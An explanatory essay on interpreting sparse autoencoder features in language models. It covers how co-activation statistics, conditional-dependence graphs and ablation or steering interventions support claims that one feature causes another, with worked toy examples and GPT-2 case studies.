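# Causal dependencies between sparse autoencoder features: mechanism or correlation?

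## What a feature is, and what it means for one to cause another

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a combination of a few "features". Many features match something a person can name, such as the state of Texas, a plural noun, or the start of a relative clause. Researchers also connect features in graphs, where an edge represents the influence of one feature on another. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built such graphs for subject-verb agreement and interpreted them as a small grammatical algorithm, in which some features detect the number of the subject and later ones promote the matching verb form. If such interpretations are right, they explain how a model arrives at its output. But an edge can mean several things, and whether an interpretation is right depends on which meaning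 applies.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024, arrives at "Austin" when it has to continue the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model may do something like this, or it may have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training text. If a feature for Texas is active while the model computes its answer, does the model use that feature to get from Dallas to Austin?

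### Tokens, layers and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and outputs new tokens one at a time. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes a contribution and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

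The layers come in two kinds. An attention layer moves information between positions, so it can bring something about "Dallas" to the position where the answer has to appear. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works within one position, using many simple units called neurons. The numbers at any of these places on a given token are the model's activations. Every layer adds to a shared vector, so an early layer's contribution can reach a late layer directly, by staying in the sum, or indirectly, by changing what the layers in between compute.

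### Why single neurons were hard to read

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each is active for several things that seem unrelated, which makes single neurons harder to use as units of analysis. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a layer represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up interference from others.

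Overlap causes little error when features are rarely active at the same time. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. A positive h means that the first feature is on, and a negative h means that the second is. This fails only when both are on and cancel out. If each is on for one token in a hundred, independently of the other, this nonlinear reading captures about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature, while the best linear reading captures only half. Three features can likewise share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. One active feature of strength t gives readings of t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers it exactly. When all three are equally active, they sum to zero, which is indistinguishable from none being active.

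Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two perpendicular features sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both, but a rotation can separate them. Researchers still disagree about how much individual neurons mix concepts.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo superposition. It writes one activation as a sum over a large stock of directions, of which only a few take part at a time:

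x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

Here x is the activation, each v is a direction of length one, each f is the strength of that direction on the current token, b is a constant bias, and ε is the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. A feature is one direction v together with its strength f, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Marks and colleagues learned 64 features for every activation dimension in a small model, Pythia-70M, and their error terms still accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance.

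For example, an SAE might decompose a two-dimensional activation, x = (2.8, 0.8), using a bias of (0.1, 0.1) and a dictionary of three features: "Texas" along (1, 0), "capital" along (0, 1) and "Dallas" along (0.6, 0.8). If the SAE assigns strengths of 2 to "Texas", 0 to "capital" and 1 to "Dallas", the features sum to (2.6, 0.8). Adding the bias gives (2.7, 0.9), which leaves an error term of (0.1, −0.1).

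The same activation can also be described by strengths of 2.6 for "Texas", 0.8 for "capital" and 0 for "Dallas", which give exactly the same sum. The choice between the two descriptions depends on training, which rewards accurate rebuilding together with few or small strengths. The strengths total 3.0 in the description with "Dallas" and 3.4 in the one without, so an SAE that penalises total strength favours the description with "Dallas". That objective does not take into account what later layers do with the activation. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that accurate rebuilding does not guarantee a unique dictionary, and that correlated concepts can support substantively different decompositions.

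To keep the description short, the SAE computes a provisional strength for every feature and then applies a selection rule that sets most of them to zero. ReLU keeps every positive value, so training adds a penalty on total strength (the L1 penalty), which keeps the active set small but also shrinks the strengths that remain. JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold. TopK keeps the k largest values, with the same k for every input. Given provisional strengths of 2, 0.3 and 1, ReLU keeps all three, JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 drops the 0.3, and TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 2. The choice of rule affects counts of which features appear together, since under TopK a feature can drop to zero just because others have grown stronger.

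A transcoder is structured like an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so it imitates a computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. Its error term is the part of the output that it fails to predict. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders because features are hard to trace through MLP layers. An SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Tracing a feature through such a layer either produces an unmanageably large circuit or fails to separate what the layer does on a particular input from what it does in general. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper to Lindsey and colleagues' study, replaces a model's MLP layers with transcoders and draws its graphs on the resulting replacement model.

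### Observing a feature and setting it

Two features can be active on the same tokens without either affecting the other. James Woodward gives a similar example in *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Falling air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and causes storms, so a low reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that disconnects X from whatever normally determines it, sets it to x and leaves every other mechanism alone. In this notation, P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) is equal to P(storm).

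On Woodward's interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention alone must determine the value of X, and it must affect Y only through X. It must also have no common source with Y's other causes, and it must leave those causes unchanged. A drug trial doesn't meet these conditions if being given a pill helps patients independently of the drug it contains.

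Neural networks suit this account unusually well, because a researcher can halt the computation, overwrite one number and let the rest run on. Marks and colleagues write the effect of doing so as

m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where x now stands for the prompt, a is the component that the researcher sets, a′ is its replacement value, and m is any quantity that the run yields. In their example the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If a neuron's value from the plural prompt raises m on the singular prompt, that neuron influences the choice of verb. With another feature's strength as m, the formula gives the effect of one feature on another. Ablation takes zero or an average as the replacement value, patching takes the value from another prompt, and steering adds a chosen amount of the feature's direction.

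Ablating "Dallas" in the two-dimensional example means subtracting its contribution of (0.6, 0.8) while leaving the error term in place, which changes the activation from (2.8, 0.8) to (2.2, 0). Because the "Dallas" and "Texas" directions overlap, this also reduces the activation along the "Texas" direction from 2.8 to 2.2. A later layer that reads along that direction would receive a smaller value even if the model had no step from Dallas to Texas.

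### Total and direct effects

Suppose that "Dallas" (D) feeds "Texas" (T), that "Texas" feeds a feature promoting the output "Austin" (A), and that "Dallas" also reaches "Austin" by a shortcut:

T = 0.8D  
A = 0.5T + 0.1D

Raising D by one unit raises T by 0.8, which raises A by 0.4, and the shortcut adds another 0.1. The total effect of D on A is therefore 0.5, and the direct effect is 0.1. To measure the direct effect, a researcher holds T fixed with one intervention and changes D with another. Marks and colleagues compute what is called an indirect effect, because it measures how a change of prompt affects the output through the component a. The same quantity is a total effect of a on the output.

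Whether an edge is direct depends on which features the graph includes. A graph without a "Texas" feature would show the whole 0.5 as a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin", unless its error terms captured the missing step.

A total effect can also mislead by being zero when one variable does affect another. Woodward points out that in equations of this form, two routes may cancel. If the shortcut were −0.4, changing D alone would not change A, even though D affects A directly. Redundancy can also hide an effect. A geneticist may disable one gene complex and see no change in a trait because a second complex, normally inactive, takes over. Holding the second complex inactive while varying the first would reveal the effect. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a feature.

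### Co-occurrence, influence and route

An edge between "Dallas" and "Texas" could represent any of three claims. The co-occurrence claim is that the two features tend to be active together. The influence claim is that changing the activation of "Dallas" changes the activation of "Texas". The route claim is that the model, when nobody intervenes, produces its answer through the step from "Dallas" to "Texas".

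Co-occurrence data alone cannot establish that one feature influences another. Suppose we add independent noise to the two equations, so that T = 0.8D + U and A = 0.5T + 0.1D + V. Substituting for T in the second equation gives A = 0.5D + (0.5U + V). As a causal model, this rewritten version has no arrow from "Texas" to "Austin", yet it implies exactly the same correlations as the original. Woodward uses a pair of systems like this to show that the causal content of a model is in what it implies about interventions, since the two models differ only in what happens when someone sets T.

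Intervening on a feature can change a model's output through a different route from the one the model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues work through a small case, following an argument by Makelov and colleagues. A model has three internal coordinates, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Prompt A produces (2, 0, 1) and prompt B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate has no effect on the output, and the second is zero on both prompts. A researcher then patches prompt B with prompt A's value along the direction that mixes the first two coordinates equally. The state becomes (1, 1, 0) and the output becomes 1, as on prompt A. But the patch uses a difference in the first coordinate, which the model ignores, to change the second, while the third, which produces the output on prompt A,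 stays at zero.

The extra content of the route claim is close to what philosophers of science call a mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, analysed mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a looser definition that many philosophers now share, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. In the Dallas prompt, the phenomenon is the completion "Austin" and the parts are features. Their activities are strengthening or weakening one another, and their organisation is the order of these effects across layers and token positions.

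The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) notes that a randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing the mechanism, meaning the steps between input and outcome. Philosophers disagree about how many of these steps an explanation must include. Carl Craver classed the original Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse as a "mechanism sketch" because it gave membrane channels a role but left out what opens and closes them. Others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. A feature graph with large error terms is at best a sketch in Craver's sense, though it can still have the right steps in the right order.

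These distinctions also determine what evidence a claim needs. For claims about a feature's mechanistic role, Lamsiyah and colleagues rate joint activation as weak evidence and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they require, among other things, controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways. Shi and colleagues reserve the top level of their six-level scale for explanations that correctly predict the results of changes they were not fitted to. They rank a substitute that only preserves a model's outputs two levels lower, because it may produce those outputs through different steps.

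On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" might be active only because text about Dallas is so often about Texas, while the model gets the answer from a memorised link between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin". Or "Texas" might be able to change the answer even though the model doesn't ordinarily use it. Later layers could contain a general connection from states to capitals, so that swapping "Texas" for "California" changes the answer, while without the swap the model relies on the memorised link. Or the model might ordinarily depend on "Texas" to get from the city to the capital. It could also use both the chain and the shortcut, as in the equations for D, T and A, and the question would then be how much each contributes to the answer.

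## Graphs drawn from activation statistics

The easiest way to connect features does not require intervening on the model. A researcher runs the model on a large body of text, records how strongly each feature is active on each token, and links features whose records are related. Some methods use no text and compare only the directions in the dictionaries. These approaches can cover a whole dictionary at once, whereas interventions usually test a few features on chosen prompts. The resulting edges directly support the claim that features co-occur, and any further claim depends on what else could have produced the same records.

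### Features that are active together

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, built a co-activation graph for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. Their SAEs had 24,576 features per layer, which makes about 300,000 features and more than six billion pairs in adjacent layers. They recorded activations on 10 million tokens and computed four measures for each pair. One is the Pearson correlation between the two strengths. The other three count tokens, treating a feature as active when it reaches at least 20 per cent of its own maximum:

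Jaccard similarity = both active / at least one active  
Sufficiency = both active / earlier feature active  
Necessity = both active / later feature active

If the earlier feature is active on 100 tokens, the later one on 50 and both on 40, the Jaccard similarity is 0.36 (40/110), the sufficiency is 0.4 (40/100) and the necessity is 0.8 (40/50).

A very high correlation usually means that a feature has a near-copy in the next layer. One chain of features for panic runs through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 or more at every step. When two earlier features both have a necessity close to 1 for a later feature, the relationship resembles an AND gate. For example, a feature for Estonia was almost never active without two features from the layer below, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. But the counts would be the same if the model computed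 the Estonia feature from only one of these and the other happened to be active on the same tokens.

Balcells and colleagues also ablated earlier features and measured the average change in later ones. The Pearson correlation corresponded only weakly to this causal effect. They concluded that the graph often points to causal relationships but "should primarily be considered correlational".

Co-activation within a single layer can show how a dictionary divides up a concept. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found clusters in which different features correspond to different meanings of a word, and several are active when the meaning is ambiguous. One cluster covers the range between "how" in "how are you?" and "how" in "you don't realise how tough this is". Interpreting each feature separately would miss what they represent together.

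### Dependence that other features do not explain

Two features may be correlated only because both depend on a third. Conditional-dependence methods try to remove such pairs by checking whether one feature still helps to predict another, given the values of all the rest. A common procedure is the nodewise LASSO, which predicts each feature B from the other features X₁, X₂, … by choosing weights w that minimise

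Σ (B − w₁X₁ − w₂X₂ − …)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where the first sum runs over the recorded tokens. The penalty, whose strength is λ, sets most weights to exactly zero, and the features with non-zero weights become B's neighbours. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* shows that this procedure recovers the conditional independence structure of data from a multivariate normal distribution, provided that the graph is sparse and there is enough data. SAE activations are mostly zero and, under the usual selection rules, never negative, so for them the result is an approximation.

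Suppose that A = C + U and B = C + V, where C, U and V are independent and each has a variance of 1. A and B have a correlation of 0.5. A regression of B on A alone gives A a weight of 0.5, but including C reduces A's weight to 0 and gives C a weight of 1. The edge between A and B therefore disappears only if the dictionary has a feature for C.

Conditioning can also create an edge. If A and B are independent and S = A + B + U, again with variances of 1, the best linear prediction of B is 0.5S − 0.5A. A gets a non-zero weight although neither A nor B affects the other.

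*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the nodewise LASSO to GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. A screening step first narrows each feature's possible neighbours. Because there are so many pairs, a null calibration then compares the resulting edges with those expected by chance. The graphs are sparse and fall into modules, many of which link features with related meanings. Neither raw correlation nor the similarity of feature directions explains the graphs well. They are also stable under resampling, which is evidence that the dependence is a real property of the activations on the text studied, but does not show whether the features interact.

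*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses a version for features that are simply on or off. It fits an Ising model, originally a model of magnetism, in which sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active, and Jᵢⱼ for the tendency of two features to be active together, given the other features. The aim is to find groups of features that jointly represent one continuous concept. Mostly positive couplings suggest that a fixed group represents the concept together, while mixed signs suggest overlapping and redundant features. The couplings, which the paper calls direct interactions, are direct only in the statistical sense that the other recorded features do not account for them.

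### Similar directions in different layers

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match features across layers by the cosine similarity of their directions. They compare a feature in the residual stream after a layer with features in the residual stream before the layer, the layer's MLP output and its attention output, and find the closest match in each. A close match only in the earlier residual stream suggests that the layer passed the feature on. If the only close match is in the MLP or attention output, that component may have introduced the feature. They repeat the search layer by layer to build a "flow graph" of the feature's likely history.

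They tested these matches on Gemma 2 2B by subtracting the matched feature's contribution and checking whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked more often than removing a random one of the five closest. When a feature had active matches in several places, removing one had less effect, which suggests the others could partly make up for its loss.

These tests are stronger evidence than similarity alone because they intervene in the model. However, a direction stays in the residual stream unless a layer cancels it. Removing a feature therefore lowers the reading along any similar direction, as with "Dallas" and "Texas", even if the layer in between computes nothing. A successful deactivation may show only that the same information persisted. Cosine similarity can also miss real computation, since an MLP can turn a "Texas" feature into an "Austin" feature with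 a perpendicular direction.

### Two models with identical activations

Suppose that a source C drives two features, A and B, in one of two ways:

Model 1: A = 2C and B = 3C  
Model 2: A = 2C and B = 1.5A

| C | A in both models | B in both models | B after ablating A, model 1 | B after ablating A, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Both models produce the same activations on every input, so recording more text would not distinguish them. In each model, the correlation between A and B is 1, as are their Jaccard similarity, sufficiency and necessity if any non-zero value counts as active. But when C = 1, ablating A leaves B at 3 in model 1 and reduces it to 0 in model 2.

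Conditioning on C does not help either. B equals 3C, 1.5A and any weighted average of the two, so all of these fit the data equally well. The LASSO selects the one with the smallest total weight, which is 1.5 on A rather than 3 on C, so it joins A to B in both models. If the researcher first rescales the variables to have the same variance, all of these have the same total weight and the choice is arbitrary.

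Relations between real features are rarely this exact. If A = 2C + U, where U is an independent influence, B would vary with U in model 2 but not in model 1, so we could tell the models apart from a record of all three variables. But this works only if the dictionary contains C, and we cannot tell from the records whether a common source is missing. The order of the layers determines which way an arrow could point, since a feature in a later layer cannot affect one in an earlier layer within a single pass through the model, but a common source could still explain the correlation.

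Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Pearl's "causal ladder", which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals, to argue that evidence on one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. For example, if activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, it does not follow that the layer computes the refusal. They argue that interpretability papers often report evidence of association in causal language.

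### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) try to infer causal edges from recorded activations. They ran GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, on 300 questions from each of the reasoning benchmarks ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. For each question, they averaged the layer 12 residual stream over all tokens to get one vector of 1,024 numbers. They trained a separate TopK SAE for each benchmark, with 256 features and exactly 13 active per question. These SAEs are unusually small, with a quarter as many features as the activation has dimensions.

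The next step learns a graph over the 64 features that are most often active. If X is the table of their strengths, with one row per question, the method looks for a table of weights W such that X ≈ XW, by minimising

‖X − XW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W)

The first term measures the error of the predictions and the second keeps the number of edges small. The third penalises loops:

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64

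W∘W contains the squared weights, and its exponential adds up their products along every path. Only paths that return to their starting point contribute to the trace, so h is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. Meherab and colleagues attribute this penalty to a method called DAGMA, but the title of the DAGMA paper describes a log-determinant. The resulting graphs have between 226 and 260 edges.

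Ruling out loops gives every edge a direction, but not necessarily a causal one. In the two-model example, the method has to leave some variable unexplained, and the error is smallest if that is C, which has the smallest values. The method can then predict B from A with a weight of 1.5 or from C with a weight of 3, and it uses A because larger weights are penalised more. It therefore returns the chain C → A → B whichever model produced the data.

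To test their graphs, Meherab and colleagues define a Causal Fidelity Score, which they base on "ablations". For each feature i, they set its column in X to zero, recompute XW, and average the absolute change over the features to which i has an edge with a weight above 0.01. But XW is a linear formula, and zeroing xᵢ removes exactly xᵢWᵢⱼ from the prediction for feature j. The "ablation effect" is therefore

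Δᵢ = (total strength of feature i over all questions) × (average weight of those edges)

If a feature has a total strength of 100 and two outgoing edges with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, its effect is 30, which can be calculated from these numbers without running GPT-2.

An ablation in GPT-2 itself could not have confirmed these edges, because all the features come from layer 12, and the model has already computed that layer's whole vector before the SAE encodes it. Changing one feature can affect later layers but not another layer-12 feature, unless the SAE encodes the altered vector again, in which case the activations of features with overlapping directions would also change. The edges must therefore reflect something else, such as common sources in earlier layers or competition between features, since only 13 can be active at once. Meherab and colleagues list the use of a single layer as a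 limitation and suggest that graphs over several layers may match the computation better.

The score compares the 20 features with the most outgoing edges with 20 random ones. It divides the effect of each chosen feature by that of a random feature and averages the ratios. Any divisor below 0.001 counts as 0.001, and any ratio above 10 counts as 10. The Causal Concept Graphs score 5.65 on average, against 1.03 for random selection. Choosing features by their average strength scores 2.48. A baseline named after ROME, a technique for locating and editing facts in a model, scores 3.38, but it ranks features by variance instead of using ROME's tracing procedure.

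The selection rule favours the graph's choices because it picks features by their outgoing edges, and their effects are then measured through the same edges. Meherab and colleagues note that the random features often have no outgoing edges, which makes their effect about zero. A chosen feature with an effect of 30 then gets a ratio of 30,000, which the cap reduces to 10. If half the ratios reached the cap and the rest averaged 1.3, the score would be 5.65. A large ratio to a near-zero effect is not evidence that the chosen feature has a large effect, although Meherab and colleagues call their score a lower bound because of the cap. They suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing edges, which would make the comparison fairer.

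The random baseline of 1.03 is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. If half the features had no outgoing edges, the ratio between two randomly chosen features would average at least 2.75 under the same rules.

The differences between methods are statistically significant across 15 runs, but they are differences within the fitted equations. The paper's interpretation of the individual benchmarks is also doubtful. LogiQA has the highest score, which the paper links to the dataset's cleaner deductive structure. However, the paper also reports LogiQA prompt lengths close to zero words, because the dataset stores the context in separate fields. If GPT-2 received those prompts, it had almost no text to reason about.

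### Predicting an intervention from observations

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, analyse what recorded activations can reveal about interventions. Their results concern the effect of a feature on the model's output, but the argument also applies if the output is replaced by a later feature's strength before the selection rule. They write H for the activation, F(H) for the output and Δ(H) for the change that an intervention makes to H. The quantity they want to know is

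α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each coordinate of H, and E is an average over prompts. The full expression is a first-order estimate of the intervention's effect. For a single prompt, attribution patching computes the same quantity.

Ordinary prompts reveal F only at the activations they produce. Let ζ be a direction perpendicular to every difference between those activations, and let x₁ be one of them. Then the function

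F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

gives the same output as F on every recorded prompt, because the added term is zero there. But the intervention's effect under F_ζ differs by ū · ζ, where ū is the average change that the intervention makes. If ū points even partly outside the directions in which the recorded activations vary, some choice of ζ produces any effect at all, positive or negative. No correlation, statistical test or other score computed from the records can then determine the effect.

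The two-model example is a case of this. If we write the activation as (A, C), the records all lie along the direction (2, 1). With x₁ = (0, 0) and ζ = (1.5, −3), which is perpendicular to that direction, the added term is 1.5A − 3C. Adding it to model 1, B = 3C, gives model 2, B = 1.5A.

Guo and colleagues group prompts by task, answer and length, and no group in their evaluation has more than eleven prompts. The activations in a group therefore vary in at most ten directions out of thousands, and over 99.9 per cent of a typical steering vector's length lies outside those ten. Much more varied text might cover every direction, and the recorded activations could then in principle determine the effect of steering, though a simple statistic could still get it wrong.

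To show how, they consider a linear probe, which here means a regression of the output on one feature's reading. Multiplying its slope by the average size of the edit gives a predicted change, ρ. The gap between this prediction and α splits exactly into three parts:

ρ − α = s + c − e

| Part of the gap | Source of the difference | Example | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, the Stein residual | The slope across prompts differs from the average local slope | H is −1 or 1, F = H³, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
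| c, the omitted-variable term | Other coordinates vary with the reading, but the edit does not move them in the same way | H has two equal coordinates, F reads the second, and the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| e, the edit-gradient covariance | The size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity | H is 0 or 2, F = H²/4, and the edit sets H to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The omitted-variable term is the error in predicting, from the records of model 1, that changing A will change B. The last example shows a limit of α itself. Setting H to 0 changes the output by −0.5 on average, as the probe predicts, but the first-order estimate is twice as large.

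The first-order gradient estimate did much better than the probe. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as recalling capitals, completing patterns and adding numbers. When they ablated single features and the output changed, the gradient estimate predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe.

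The probe reads only the last token, whereas the ablation removes the feature at every position but the first. If the feature is inactive at the end of the prompt, the probe predicts no change, and Guo and colleagues count that as a disagreement. The figures above therefore do not mean that the probe chose the wrong direction more often than chance. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over positions, which nearly eliminated predictions of no change, but these probes still disagreed in sign with α in 16 to 54 per cent of cases.

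In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a feature-importance method that accounts for correlations between features, selected 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating its top-ranked feature changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though this edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient gave close estimates of both changes. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient-based selection to do better, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

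### Organising a dictionary and choosing what to test

Activation statistics are useful for tasks that do not require causal edges. Balcells and colleagues used their graph to find automatically written feature labels that were probably wrong, by looking for strongly connected features with unrelated descriptions. They also found near-copies of features across layers, which suggests that the dictionaries of separately trained SAEs partly duplicate one another.

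Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, organise the features active on a biology textbook by co-activation. They first remove features that are just as typical of history and geology textbooks, then link the rest by Jaccard similarity, based on how often they appear in the same sentence, paragraph or chapter. Sentences from the same chapter activate features in the same region of the graph, and some features connect neighbouring topics. The match with the chapters is not fully independent evidence, because the filtering already considers how concentrated a feature is in particular chapters. A reader can still use the graph to find features by topic, regardless of how the model uses them. Winnicki and colleagues build a second graph with a transcoder to study which features in one layer support features in the next.

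Statistics can also narrow down what to test. A dictionary may contain billions of possible feature pairs, and some researchers have used groups of co-active features as hypotheses, then tested them by ablation. Guo and colleagues accept that discovery scores "remain useful for finding candidate features". In their comparison, sets of up to ten features chosen by α had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, in all 28 combinations of model and task. The advantage over FDFI was smaller, and its confidence interval included zero once they allowed for variation between tasks. The number of candidates a researcher keeps can matter as much as the score. In the Turkish example, FDFI's full list of 39 features included the one with the larger effect, but its top ten did not.

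## Measuring one dependency by intervention

Recorded activations can suggest that "Dallas" influences "Texas". To test this, a researcher changes "Dallas" while the model is running and checks whether "Texas" responds. For one pair of features, the procedure is:

1. Choose a prompt, a token position and a layer. Run the model normally and record its activations.
2. Encode the activation x at that position with the layer's SAE, which gives the strength f of the earlier feature.
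3. Choose a new strength f′ and add the resulting change to x.
4. Run the remaining layers from the edited activation.
5. Encode the activation at a later layer with that layer's SAE, and subtract the later feature's strength in the normal run. Compare the model's outputs in the same way.

The edit in step 3 is

x′ = x + (f′ − f)v

where v is the feature's direction. The bias, the other features and the error term all stay as they were. A simpler method inserts the SAE's edited reconstruction in place of x, but this also deletes the error term, so the result mixes two changes.

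In the two-dimensional example, x is (2.8, 0.8), the reconstruction is (2.7, 0.9), and "Dallas" has a strength of 1 along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a feature in the next layer has a strength equal to the first coordinate minus 2, or zero if that is negative. Its normal strength is 0.8. Ablating "Dallas" with the error term kept gives (2.2, 0) and a strength of 0.2, so the effect is −0.6. Inserting the edited reconstruction instead gives (2.1, 0.1) and a strength of 0.1. The effect appears to be −0.7, but 0.1 of this comes from losing the error term.

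The procedure measures a total effect. If the two SAEs are at adjacent layers, no other feature in the graph lies between them, so the total and direct effects are the same.

### An example in GPT-2 small

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* applies this procedure to the prompt "Copyright (C", after which GPT-2 small predicts a closing bracket with 82.3 per cent probability. The study uses an SAE at every layer, sets each feature to zero in turn, and records the change in every feature of the next layer. It keeps only the largest effects that form paths. This leaves four separate graphs of features: one for being inside brackets, two for words starting with C, and one for acronyms.

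Most of these paths connect features with similar meanings. Such an edge may show only that the residual stream carried a direction forward, as with the flow graphs in the previous section.

To test its interpretations, the study ablated each whole graph on a new prompt. As a control, it ablated an arbitrary feature, number 0, in each of the same layers.

| Graph | Prompt | Token | Normal probability | Fall after ablating the graph | Fall after the control |
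|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with" | ")" | 42.2% | 42.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" | 99.9% | 80.7 points | 1.5 points |
| First C-word graph | "According to a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.8 points |

The control supports the first two interpretations but not the third. Without the control, the C-word result would look as convincing as the bracket result, because both ablations removed the leading token entirely. The C-word graph did have some specific effect, as the second most likely token, "iti", fell by 10.4 points, compared with 1.9 in the control.

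Two further tests were less encouraging. Ablating everything except the features in a graph ruined the model's output, so the graphs are not sufficient. Ablating the graph's features on hundreds of random passages had no consistent effect on average but added noise, whereas one might expect no effect at all where the features have no role.

### Which value, which tokens and how large a change

Zero is a reasonable replacement value for an SAE feature because the feature is already zero on most tokens. Ablating to zero also needs no second prompt. But zero may be unnatural on the chosen prompt. For example, the model might never produce an activation with its bracket features off on a token inside a bracket.

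Replacing a feature's activation with its average makes sense when the feature is nearly always active, because later layers still receive the usual amount. It makes less sense for a sparse feature, because the average can be a value the feature never takes. For example, a feature with an activation of 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.1.

Patching from a matched prompt, such as "The teachers" for "The teacher", sets the feature to a value it really takes and tests one specific difference. But it misses any dependency on what the two prompts share. If a noun feature is equally strong on both, patching it changes nothing, even if the model relies on it heavily.

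The results also depend on the prompts. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) scored the features of a Pythia-70M SAE by their estimated effect on the output. On subject-verb agreement prompts, the top 5 per cent of features included 55 of the 56 in the agreement circuit that Marks and colleagues had found. On general text, the scores recovered only 4 per cent of the circuit.

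Editing one token position shows where a feature matters. Ablating the "Dallas" feature at the end of the prompt may do nothing if the model uses the feature at the word "Dallas" and moves the result forward through attention. Editing every position catches this case, but it gives a total effect across positions, which doesn't show where the influence begins. The code for the GPT-2 graphs edits all positions.

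Ablation tests whether a feature's current activity affects a later feature. Steering can also test a feature that is off, so it shows what the feature could do, which may be more than it does on ordinary prompts. If the later feature is off, ablating a feature that supports it shows no effect, because the later feature's strength cannot fall below zero. The researcher then has to record the later feature's value before the selection rule is applied.

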